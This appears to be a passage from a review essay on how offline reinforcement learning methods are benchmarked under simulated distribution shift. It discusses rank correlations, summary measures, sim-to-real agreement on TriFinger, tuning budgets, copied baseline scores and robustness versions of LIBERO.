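$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. RobustRLlib's tables can't be used for this calculation because they give average gains for each type of method. The scores of individual methods appear only in charts.

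Smaller experiments suggest that the ranking often changes. On HalfCheetah, random sensor errors moved RORL from first to last of three methods, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. OTDF's much larger lead over DROCO also disappeared when Qiao and colleagues resized the robot's body.

Among methods that have learned the task, the nominal ranking is weak evidence of their ranking after a change. Nominal scores are more useful for identifying methods that have failed to learn the task. SAC-10, for example, had not learned to hop, and it stayed last on Hopper under every kind of sensor error.

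### Ways of summarising scores under shift

Even with complete results, the ranking of methods can depend on how a researcher combines them. Suppose method A scores 100 in the nominal environment and 70, 50, 30 and 10 under four increasingly severe shifts, while method B scores 80 in the nominal environment and 60, 45, 35 and 20 under the same shifts. Method A ranks first by the mean of all five scores (52 against 48), but method B ranks first by the lowest score (20 against 10).

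| Summary | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal score | 100 | 80 | A |
| Mean of the four shifted scores | 40 | 40 | tie |
| Mean including the nominal score | 52 | 48 | A |
| Average height of the curve from nominal to the severest shift | 51.3 | 47.5 | A |
| Mean of the two worst scores | 20 | 27.5 | B |
| Worst score | 10 | 20 | B |
| Mean shifted score as a share of nominal | 40% | 50% | B |

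Researchers use several of these measures. Chen and colleagues report means, while Qiao and colleagues compare the share of the nominal score that each method loses. Gu and colleagues mention average and worst-case scoring, and cite *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark that defines ranges of changes for six MuJoCo tasks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing online agents against false observations, offers a wider choice of measures. They include the area under the curve of return against disturbance size, and conditional value at risk, which is the mean of the worst chosen fraction of results, such as the two worst scores in the table.

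A mean depends on which shifts the researcher includes. If the test had one more mild shift, under which A scored 85 and B scored 70, A would lead by 49 to 46 even though neither policy had changed. An equal-weighted mean also treats every tested shift as equally likely. If severe shifts were known to be more common in deployment, they should get more weight, which would favour B.

The worst score doesn't require any probabilities, but it can only fall as the researcher adds harsher tests. It also ignores all the other scores, so a method could rank last because of a single setting that will never occur in practice.

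The share of its nominal score that a policy retains is useful for measuring how fragile the policy is, but a useless policy can have a high share. SAC-10's score on Hopper rose from 0.8 to an average of 1.4 under the lowest-value attack, so it retained 175% of its nominal score even though it could not hop. A company choosing between A and B would learn most from the ten original scores.

### Why return doesn't measure caution

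A policy can keep a high return after a change while wearing out the robot or endangering people nearby, because return measures only what the reward formula includes. If the formula has a reward for opening a drawer but no penalty for strain on the joints, a gentle policy and a violent one can have the same return.

Chen and colleagues show this with a simulated robot arm that must open a drawer more than 30 centimetres. They compared two online methods, both trained with varied physics. DR-PPO is trained only to maximise reward. SPiDR-PPO also has a budget for joint-limit cost, with an extra penalty when its predictions of the next state differ from one another. They tested both under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, including heavier and lighter cabinets, changed friction and longer delays.

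Both methods opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO in none. DR-PPO had no instruction to respect the budget, so exceeding it doesn't mean the method failed at its own task. But the two policies would look equally ready for use if they were ranked only by drawer openings.

On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot, two policies had the highest performance scores under one set of changed conditions. In a separate test with delayed actions, they stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

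Pessimism in offline learning doesn't guarantee this kind of caution either. It discourages actions that are rare in the log, which may not be the dangerous ones. If every logged trajectory strains the joints, straining them isn't rare, so a pessimistic method won't discourage it unless the reward penalises it.

Another cautious response to an unfamiliar environment is to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents an imitation-learning method that uses only offline data to detect when the physics has changed too much for the policy to act reliably. In AntMaze, a robot that stopped safely and one that fell over would both get a return of 0 because neither reached the goal. To tell them apart, a benchmark would have to record falls, damage and deliberate stops separately from reward.

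### Whether simulated shifts match real ones

Simulated changes can be precise and repeatable without resembling what happens to real machines. For example, a robot on Earth will never encounter gravity 40% weaker than normal. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) lists changes that do occur, such as falling battery voltage, motors that respond differently as they warm up, joint wear, and dust that interferes with cameras.

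Chen and colleagues checked the size of two simulated changes against measurements from a real robot. The robot uses two arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse. It is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the hardware logs, the execution delay was 83 milliseconds and the command noise was 0.020 radians. Both match the second of the library's four severity levels for this task, so the tests include milder and harsher conditions than the real ones.

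This is good evidence that the range of those two settings is realistic. It doesn't show that the simulated delay and noise do as much harm as the real ones, because Chen and colleagues measured the policy's performance only in simulation. It also doesn't validate the changes to Hopper or the other tasks on which they compared the offline methods.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. At the most severe levels, the battery policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

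Gürtler and colleagues provide more direct evidence about rankings. They used TriFinger, a robot with three arms that pushes a cube to a target or lifts it into a chosen position. They collected data by running the same expert policies in a simulator and on six real robots. They then trained five offline methods on each dataset and tested each policy on the system that produced its data. The table gives success rates for the methods trained on expert data, before any tuning on the lifting task. CRR, like AWAC, imitates the more promising actions in the data.

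| Method | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Lifting, simulated | Lifting, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRR | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| AWAC | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| IQL | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| CQL | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For pushing, the simulated and real rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. For lifting, AWAC falls from second to fourth and IQL rises from fourth to second. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. With only five methods, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 17.5% of the time.

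The disagreement mattered less for choosing a method than the correlation of 0.6 suggests. CRR came first in both lifting tests, and the three methods that changed order were within 0.05 of one another on the real robots. The simulator predicted the size of the differences much less reliably. AWAC led IQL by 0.28 in simulation but scored slightly lower than IQL on the real robots. When Gürtler and colleagues used settings tuned in simulation, CRR and AWAC both scored 0.84 in the simulator but 0.54 and 0.31 on the real robots.

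On data of mixed quality, simulation predicted the best method less reliably. Before tuning, the best method in simulation differed from the best on the real robots in three of the four such comparisons. AWAC came first in simulation in all three, but on the real robots IQL won one pushing comparison and CRR won both lifting comparisons. The clearest reversal was on lifting data from policies at different stages of training, where AWAC beat CRR by 0.41 to 0.19 in simulation but lost by 0.02 to 0.18 on the real robots. Both differences were statistically significant.

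These comparisons show how well results in a simulator predict which method will learn best from real data. They don't measure deployment shift for the offline policies, because each policy was tested on the same system that produced its data. The expert policies did face such a shift, because they had trained online in another simulator with randomised physics. They lifted the cube successfully in 87% of the simulated episodes in the expert dataset but only 66% of the real ones, even though Gürtler and colleagues had picked the best of 20 training runs by testing them on the real robots.

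To find out why real data was harder to learn from, Gürtler and colleagues collected simulated datasets with up to twice the noise they had measured on the real system. Performance declined only slowly as noise increased, and the simulator already included delays. They concluded that noise and delay couldn't explain the whole gap, and that complex contacts and the bending of the robot's soft fingertips and limbs were likely causes. A benchmark that adds noise to a rigid simulated robot would miss these effects. The team also ran the offline policies on a real robot that had contributed no data, and found no significant loss in performance. The training data came from six other robots, so it already contained some variation between machines.

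*RankQ* (2026) gives an example of a missing contact effect. A policy for stacking cubes learned to drop the cube into place, which worked in a simulator where objects hardly bounced, but real cubes bounced on impact. The policy still succeeded in 84.7% of its real trials and was the fastest tested, so a policy that exploits a simulator flaw can still be useful.

A simulator can be useful even if its scores don't match real ones, as long as it ranks policies correctly and shows which changes make them fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges simulators mainly by these standards. *REALM* (2025) compares real and simulated trials of three vision-language-action models on seven tasks. Across nearly 800 pairs of trials with five kinds of change, task progress in simulation was highly correlated with real progress, and the models' rankings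 were largely consistent. These results are encouraging for carefully matched simulators of robot arms, but D4RL's Hopper has no physical counterpart, so nobody can run the same check on it.

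## Audits of published results and the incentives behind them

A policy's published score depends on how many settings the researcher tried and which tasks they chose, even when the policy runs in the simulator that produced its data. Four audits since 2021 have measured these effects. None changed the environment after training, so deployment shift would add to the instability they found.

### Tuning on the test simulator

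A researcher usually trains a policy for each of several hyperparameter combinations, runs every policy in the simulator and reports the best one. Choosing the policy this way requires online interaction, even though the training is offline. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) objected in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such methods "break the offline assumption".

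An alternative to choosing policies in the simulator is to rank them from the logged data alone. One study tested this on ten simulated tasks, training 256 policies for each. Fitted Q evaluation often found a policy close to the best. The value estimates the algorithms learned during training were much less reliable. On the humanoid tasks, these estimates ranked D4PG, which doesn't try to stay close to the data, as the best of three algorithms when it was the worst. Qin and colleagues later found almost no correlation between fitted Q evaluation's rankings and the true ones on NeoRL's Walker2d data, so how well the method works may depend on the logged data. Many researchers have continued to choose policies in the simulator.

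Trying more settings raises the expected score of the best one, even if the method is no better. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) measured this effect with results that Qin and colleagues had released from NeoRL. They defined the evaluation budget $B$ as the number of trained policies that someone can run. For each method, they calculated the expected return of the best among $B$ of its policies picked at random.

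The figures for behaviour cloning on Hopper illustrate the calculation. They imply that the three cloned policies had returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. With a budget of one, the expected return is the average of the three, 1,794. With a budget of two, the better policy has a return of 1,813 in one of the three possible pairs and 2,179 in the other two, so the average is 2,057. With a budget of three, the best policy is always included, so the expected return is 2,179.

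| Method | Policies trained | $B=1$ | $B=2$ | $B=4$ | $B=8$ | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN, which uses learned models | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

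A conventional results table would contain only the last column, where CQL leads cloning by 653. That column compares 30 attempts with CQL to three with cloning. With three attempts each, cloning leads by 107, and someone who could run at most four policies would do better with cloning. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between budgets of four and eight.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov removed this imbalance by testing equal numbers of settings for cloning, CQL and TD3+BC on simulations of energy storage, stock trading and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small. The data for these tasks contained little exploration, so CQL could overtake cloning at quite a different budget on D4RL.

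### Counting test episodes

Researchers who set the budget as a number of policies to test assume that running a policy reveals its true average return. On a real machine, each episode uses resources, and its return may be unusually high or low. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the budget in test episodes.

Their protocol requires each method to use one fixed range for each hyperparameter on all datasets, because a paper that uses different ranges for different tasks is in effect proposing a different method for each task. They drew settings at random from these ranges, trained 20 policies per method on each dataset, and stored the returns from many episodes.

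Jackson and colleagues then simulated a person who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. A bandit algorithm chose which policy to run next by adding each policy's average return so far to an allowance for uncertainty, which was larger for policies it had rarely tried, and picking the highest total. Each run produced the return of a single stored episode. After each run, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best at that point. They repeated the simulation 500 times with different sets of eight policies.

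None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine D4RL datasets. ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, was the best at some budget on five of them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) on four. Three methods that learn models of the environment, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth on datasets outside locomotion, and never beat behavior cloning there. The papers that introduced these methods had tested them only on locomotion. The methods may have been tuned too closely to those tasks, or their general approach may be less suitable for mazes and robotic hand tasks.

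More testing sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always returns 80, and four others return 100 half the time and 20 the other half, for an average of 60. After one episode each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four has returned 100 and so looks best. With only one such policy, the chance would be 50%. Further episodes correct the mistake, but someone who can run only a few may stop too soon. Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of these "distractor" policies among those that ReBRAC learned from hopper-medium.

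The test simulator can also influence training directly. A method that generates artificial episodes from a learned model needs a rule for ending them, such as when Hopper falls. Earlier implementations took this rule from the test environment's code. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but they call the practice unrealistic and encourage others to avoid it.

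Neither study ran the selected policies in a changed environment, but choosing by nominal return probably favours policies that suit the simulator's exact settings. In offline training, some hyperparameters might produce policies that take the short route beside the drop, while others produce policies that take the long, safe one. Tuning on the nominal simulator would then select a short-route policy, even though a more robust one was available.

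### Rankings that change with tuning and tasks

The largest audit covers 162,864 policies. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Nabil Omi and colleagues trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset and ran each policy for 100 episodes in the environment that produced its data.

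Across 49 datasets, the tuned policies scored considerably higher than policies retrained with the original code and published settings. Tuning also moved IQL ahead of BCQ.

To compare whole rankings, Omi and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. If no algorithms are tied, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have $\tau=1$, and rankings that agree on half the pairs have $\tau=0$.

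On the 57 datasets with continuous actions, which include the robots and mazes, most of the improvement in scores came from the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. A researcher can therefore find a strong policy for each method and still have tuned too little to compare the methods reliably.

Papers usually report how much scores vary between random seeds, but scores varied more between hyperparameter settings in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal, so variation between seeds is a reasonable guide to uncertainty only after thorough tuning.

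The choice of tasks also affected which algorithm came first. Across all 57 datasets, the best was ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions. When Omi and colleagues drew 10 of the datasets at random, a different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures 24.7% of the time. This fell to 15.5% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. By searching through 8,000 random subsets, they also found a set of 10 datasets that put Decision Transformer clearly first and a set of 12 that did the same for BCQ. Decision Transformer's original paper used 12 combinations of robot and data quality. A benchmark of normal size leaves plenty of room to choose tasks that favour a method, though this isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

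Rankings also depended on who or what produced the data. IQL did best on data from reinforcement learning agents by one of the two measures, ACT on human demonstrations and BCQ on data from scripted controllers. Rankings from different types of source had an average $\tau$ of about 0.17, so two rankings agreed on roughly 58% of pairs. For rankings from random groups of datasets of the same sizes, $\tau$ was about 0.26, or 63% agreement. Since D4RL's locomotion data comes from reinforcement learning agents, a ranking on those tasks is weak evidence of the ranking on logs of human behaviour, even for the same robot.

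These results show how well each method can do with extensive access to the test simulator. Testing 200 settings for 100 episodes each takes 20,000 episodes for one algorithm on one dataset. A company with a real robot would learn more from the early part of the curves in Jackson and colleagues' protocol.

### Two versions of Hopper

A ranking of algorithms can also change between two simulators of nominally the same robot. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared algorithms on the OpenAI Gym version of Hopper, which D4RL uses, and on the DeepMind Control Suite version. Both versions use the MuJoCo physics engine and require the robot to hop forward.

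The DeepMind robot has an extra joint in its torso, and its reward per step is always between 0 and 1. The Gym version ends an episode when the robot falls. In the DeepMind version, the episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, and a fallen robot earns nothing unless it gets up.

In the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the physics, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat soft actor-critic. In the DeepMind version, neither earned any reward, while soft actor-critic earned some but struggled. The papers that introduced these three algorithms all tested them on the Gym version.

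Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without ending episodes early, to see whether this rule explained the difference. MBPO performed poorly, but ALM and soft actor-critic got about the same returns as before, so the rule can't explain ALM's failure on the DeepMind robot. Other model-based algorithms, such as TD-MPC2, do well on that robot, so the problem isn't common to all model-based methods.

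A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without any reward. Its original paper showed a Gym Hopper performing various dynamic movements. On the DeepMind version, DIAYN learned to move straight into different motionless poses, which are easy to tell apart when falling over doesn't end the episode.

This is only indirect evidence about D4RL. Voelcker and colleagues trained every algorithm online and from scratch in each version, so they didn't test whether a policy trained in one version works in another. But if a method's success depends on one extra joint and a different reward formula, even with retraining, a score on the Gym Hopper is weak evidence about hopping robots in general.

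### Why comparisons stay on the unchanged simulator

Researchers have practical reasons to report a single score from the nominal environment. Some of these reasons appear in the papers, and others are inferred from how researchers make comparisons.

Jackson and colleagues write that researchers typically compare new methods with baseline scores quoted from earlier publications. Omi and colleagues report that some papers copy scores between versions of an environment that aren't comparable, such as v0 and v2 of the D4RL tasks.

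*Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 53.0 for CQL on hopper-medium, the same score that Mao and colleagues gave in 2024. Two separate sets of training runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point on Hopper, so the scores probably have a common source, although neither table proves it.

A copied score can differ greatly from the score another implementation would produce. Jackson and colleagues retrained CQL with their own code, which they checked against an existing library.

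| Hopper dataset | CQL's score in Qiao and colleagues | CQL's score in Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.0 | 7.6 |
| Medium-replay | 88.7 | 103.0 |
| Medium-expert | 105.9 | 12.2 |

If a new method scored 60 on hopper-medium, its score would be slightly higher than CQL's in one table and about eight times CQL's in the other.

The effect of copying on robustness tests is an inference, but a fairly direct one. A researcher can copy CQL's nominal Hopper score in a few seconds, but the score comes without a trained policy, so testing CQL on a heavier Hopper requires training it first.

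The availability of published hyperparameters also gives researchers a reason to stay with the standard tasks. ROMI, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose, scored a total of 953.5 on twelve D4RL datasets, and its closest competitor, Count-MORL, scored 927.5. They left Count-MORL out of their NeoRL comparison because nobody had published settings for it there. Omi and colleagues likewise excluded the PointMaze datasets when they checked the original CQL code, because its authors had reported no results or tuning advice for them. A researcher who moves to a less common benchmark may therefore have to drop a strong competitor or tune it from scratch. This obstacle matters more for adaptation tests than for zero-shot tests, where a frozen policy needs no new settings.

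Shared code can make it easier to depart from the standard set-up. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, propose a new optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights. They used only 10,000 samples for D4RL's locomotion tasks, about 1% of the usual amount, so their results could not be compared with earlier scores. TD3+BC scored 32.6 on hopper-medium-expert with this small dataset, against 105.2 in Jackson and colleagues' runs on the full one. The researchers ran all six baseline algorithms themselves, using code from CORL, a shared library, for three and the inventors' released code for the others. They could also have tested the resulting policies on altered robots.

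Computing time is an obstacle, but most of it probably goes to training. Jackson and colleagues report that a million updates of CQL took about 180 minutes with CORL and 10 minutes with their own code. At those speeds, training five seeds on each of twelve locomotion datasets would take about 180 hours with CORL and 10 with their code. Running a frozen policy for 10 episodes in each of 16 altered versions of Hopper adds at most 160,000 simulator steps and no training. For a researcher who already has the policies, computing time is therefore a weak reason to skip a zero-shot test on D4RL's simple robots, though it is a stronger reason when a large network must process camera images at each step.

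There is also no agreed set of changes to test. Lyu and colleagues, who built ODRL, complain that papers on changed physics often use "self-proposed environments". They call this practice unhealthy for the field because a high score in such an environment doesn't establish that a method is the best available. They compared seven earlier benchmarks, including D4RL, and found none that combined offline datasets with changes in the physics of a single task.

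This probably discourages shifted tests in two ways. A score on a researcher's own variant can't be compared with anyone else's, so it does little to support a claim of progress. Readers may also suspect that the researcher chose a shift that favors the new method. The subsets that Omi and colleagues found give some grounds for this suspicion, and someone who designs a shift can choose its size as well as the task.

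Robust methods may also look worse in a standard table. DROCO, for example, did worse than OTDF on the original HalfCheetah but better on a resized one. If reviewers and readers look mainly at nominal scores, researchers have a reason to prefer results like OTDF's. No study has measured how much this affects what researchers submit or what journals and conferences accept.

### What offline papers test on

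Jackson and colleagues list the tests that originally accompanied ten well-known offline algorithms, which nine papers introduced between 2020 and 2023.

| Test environments | Algorithms tested on them, out of ten |
|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 10 |
| D4RL Adroit hand | 5 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 4 |
| D4RL kitchen | 3 |
| Atari games | 2 |
| D4RL Maze2D | 1 |
| D4RL Flow or CARLA | 0 |

These counts include papers that used only some of the datasets. Three papers also ran tests outside these groups, including additional MuJoCo tasks and V-D4RL, but none of these is listed as a test on altered physics. The list covers influential methods rather than a random sample of papers.

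Similarly, two method papers from 2026 report all their main results in the nominal environments. ROMI's results come from D4RL's locomotion tasks and NeoRL, and AdamO's come from four groups of D4RL tasks. Two papers are far too few to estimate how common this is among the year's publications.

ROMI is a particularly informative case because its training method resembles the robust objective. It learns a model of the physics that makes pessimistic predictions. For each logged step, the model should lead to a state about as bad as the worst one within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state:

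$$\min_{\hat{s}\,:\,d(\hat{s},s')\le\xi} V(\hat{s}).$$

This pessimism is meant to protect the policy from errors in the learned model. It might also help on a robot whose movements differ slightly from those in the log, but the main experiments don't test this.

Lack of awareness is an unlikely explanation, because the first two authors, Zhongjian Qiao and Jiafei Lyu, also led the papers that introduced DROCO and ODRL, both of which test policies under changed physics. A more likely reason is that the ROMI paper's claim is about learning from limited data, which the nominal simulator is enough to test. Other papers from 2026, such as Jeong et al. and Hidaoui et al., do use held-out environments, but their subject is generalisation.

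### A common set of shifts

The audits found that even scores from the unperturbed simulator often come from different amounts of tuning, different code and different versions of the data. This weakens the best argument for keeping that simulator as the common test, which is that one test whose scores can be compared across papers is more useful than many perturbed tests whose scores can't.

The defence also applies only if every group invents its own shifts. Results on a fixed public set of shifts would be as comparable as D4RL results are now. ODRL already has most of what this requires. Its tasks have standard names, such as `ant-friction-0.5` for an Ant with half the normal friction, and Lyu and colleagues publish reference returns for all of them. ODRL's tests allow adaptation, but a researcher could run frozen policies in the same environments. RobustRLlib's configurations are another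 candidate. The choice of shifts would be partly arbitrary, as the choice of Hopper and HalfCheetah was.

Researchers could still tune to a public set of altered robots by trying many settings and reporting the one with the best average, as many do now on the original. Panaganti and colleagues, for example, tried several sizes of uncertainty set and used different values for Hopper and HalfCheetah. One remedy is to tune on some kinds of change, such as friction and gravity, and report results on others, such as joint damage. Another is to limit the number of test episodes and publish that limit, as in Jackson and colleagues' protocol.

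The set of shifts would also need to be fairly large. In Omi and colleagues' audit, ten or twelve datasets were often too few to identify the best algorithm, and results on ten or twelve shifts might be just as unstable.

### How researchers added shifted tests to LIBERO

Work on robot arms offers a precedent. LIBERO is a suite of 130 simulated tasks in which an arm follows written instructions, such as putting an object in a particular place. It has become a standard test for vision-language-action models. Since 2025, several groups have added robustness tests to it, including LIBERO-Pro (2025), LIBERO-Plus (2026) and LIBERO-VPro (2026), the last of which focuses on failures in what the robot sees.

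Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built another version in *LIBERO-MOR*, keeping 40 of the original tasks, with their goals and the program that checks for success, and adding 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity. Ten affect the camera images, four the instructions, three the robot's readings of its own position, three its actions, and two the surrounding objects. For each task and each of five random seeds, they ran one episode without a disturbance and one with each disturbance at each level. Because each disturbed episode has an undisturbed counterpart with the same task and seed, the difference in success rates measures the effect of the disturbance.

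Chen and colleagues tested seven publicly available models, without training any of them on the disturbances.

| Model | Success without disturbance | Average success with disturbances | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
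| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The models' ranking mostly stayed the same, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the changes. The top two and the bottom two kept their places. CogACT moved up from fifth to third, passing two models that had led it by one percentage point, or two episodes out of 200. That gap was too small for the ordinary test to separate the three models reliably.

The greater benefit of the disturbed tests was that they showed differences the standard score did not. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tied on the ordinary tasks but were 7.7 points apart with disturbances. Six of the seven models scored above 92% on the ordinary test, which left little room to distinguish them. Some of D4RL's tasks have a similar problem.

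Results for individual disturbances revealed weaknesses better than the average over all 22 did. When the instruction contained a distracting addition, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its ordinary success rate, while several other models kept more than 60%. UniVLA kept 2.3% under motion blur. Delaying actions harmed every model more than dropping them did. A company planning to use one of these models on a robot with a shaky camera would want the figure for blur.

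The average also depends on how many disturbances of each type the benchmark includes. Ten of the 22 change the camera images and only two change the surrounding objects. Models kept an average of 74% of their success when the objects changed and 55% when the images did, so a benchmark with more object changes would have given higher scores.

LIBERO also has limitations as a model for D4RL. The full test takes 13,400 episodes per model instead of 200. At least four robustness versions have appeared in two years, and researchers still have to agree on which one to report. Although the versions all start from LIBERO, a score on LIBERO-Plus can't be compared directly with one on LIBERO-MOR.

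Chen and colleagues could test seven models without training any from scratch because other groups had released them. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have more often shared scores and code than trained policies. Omi and colleagues have reduced this obstacle by releasing every policy from their audit, with its settings and nominal score. Anyone with the software can load the policies trained on Hopper's data, make the robot heavier and measure any change in the ranking.
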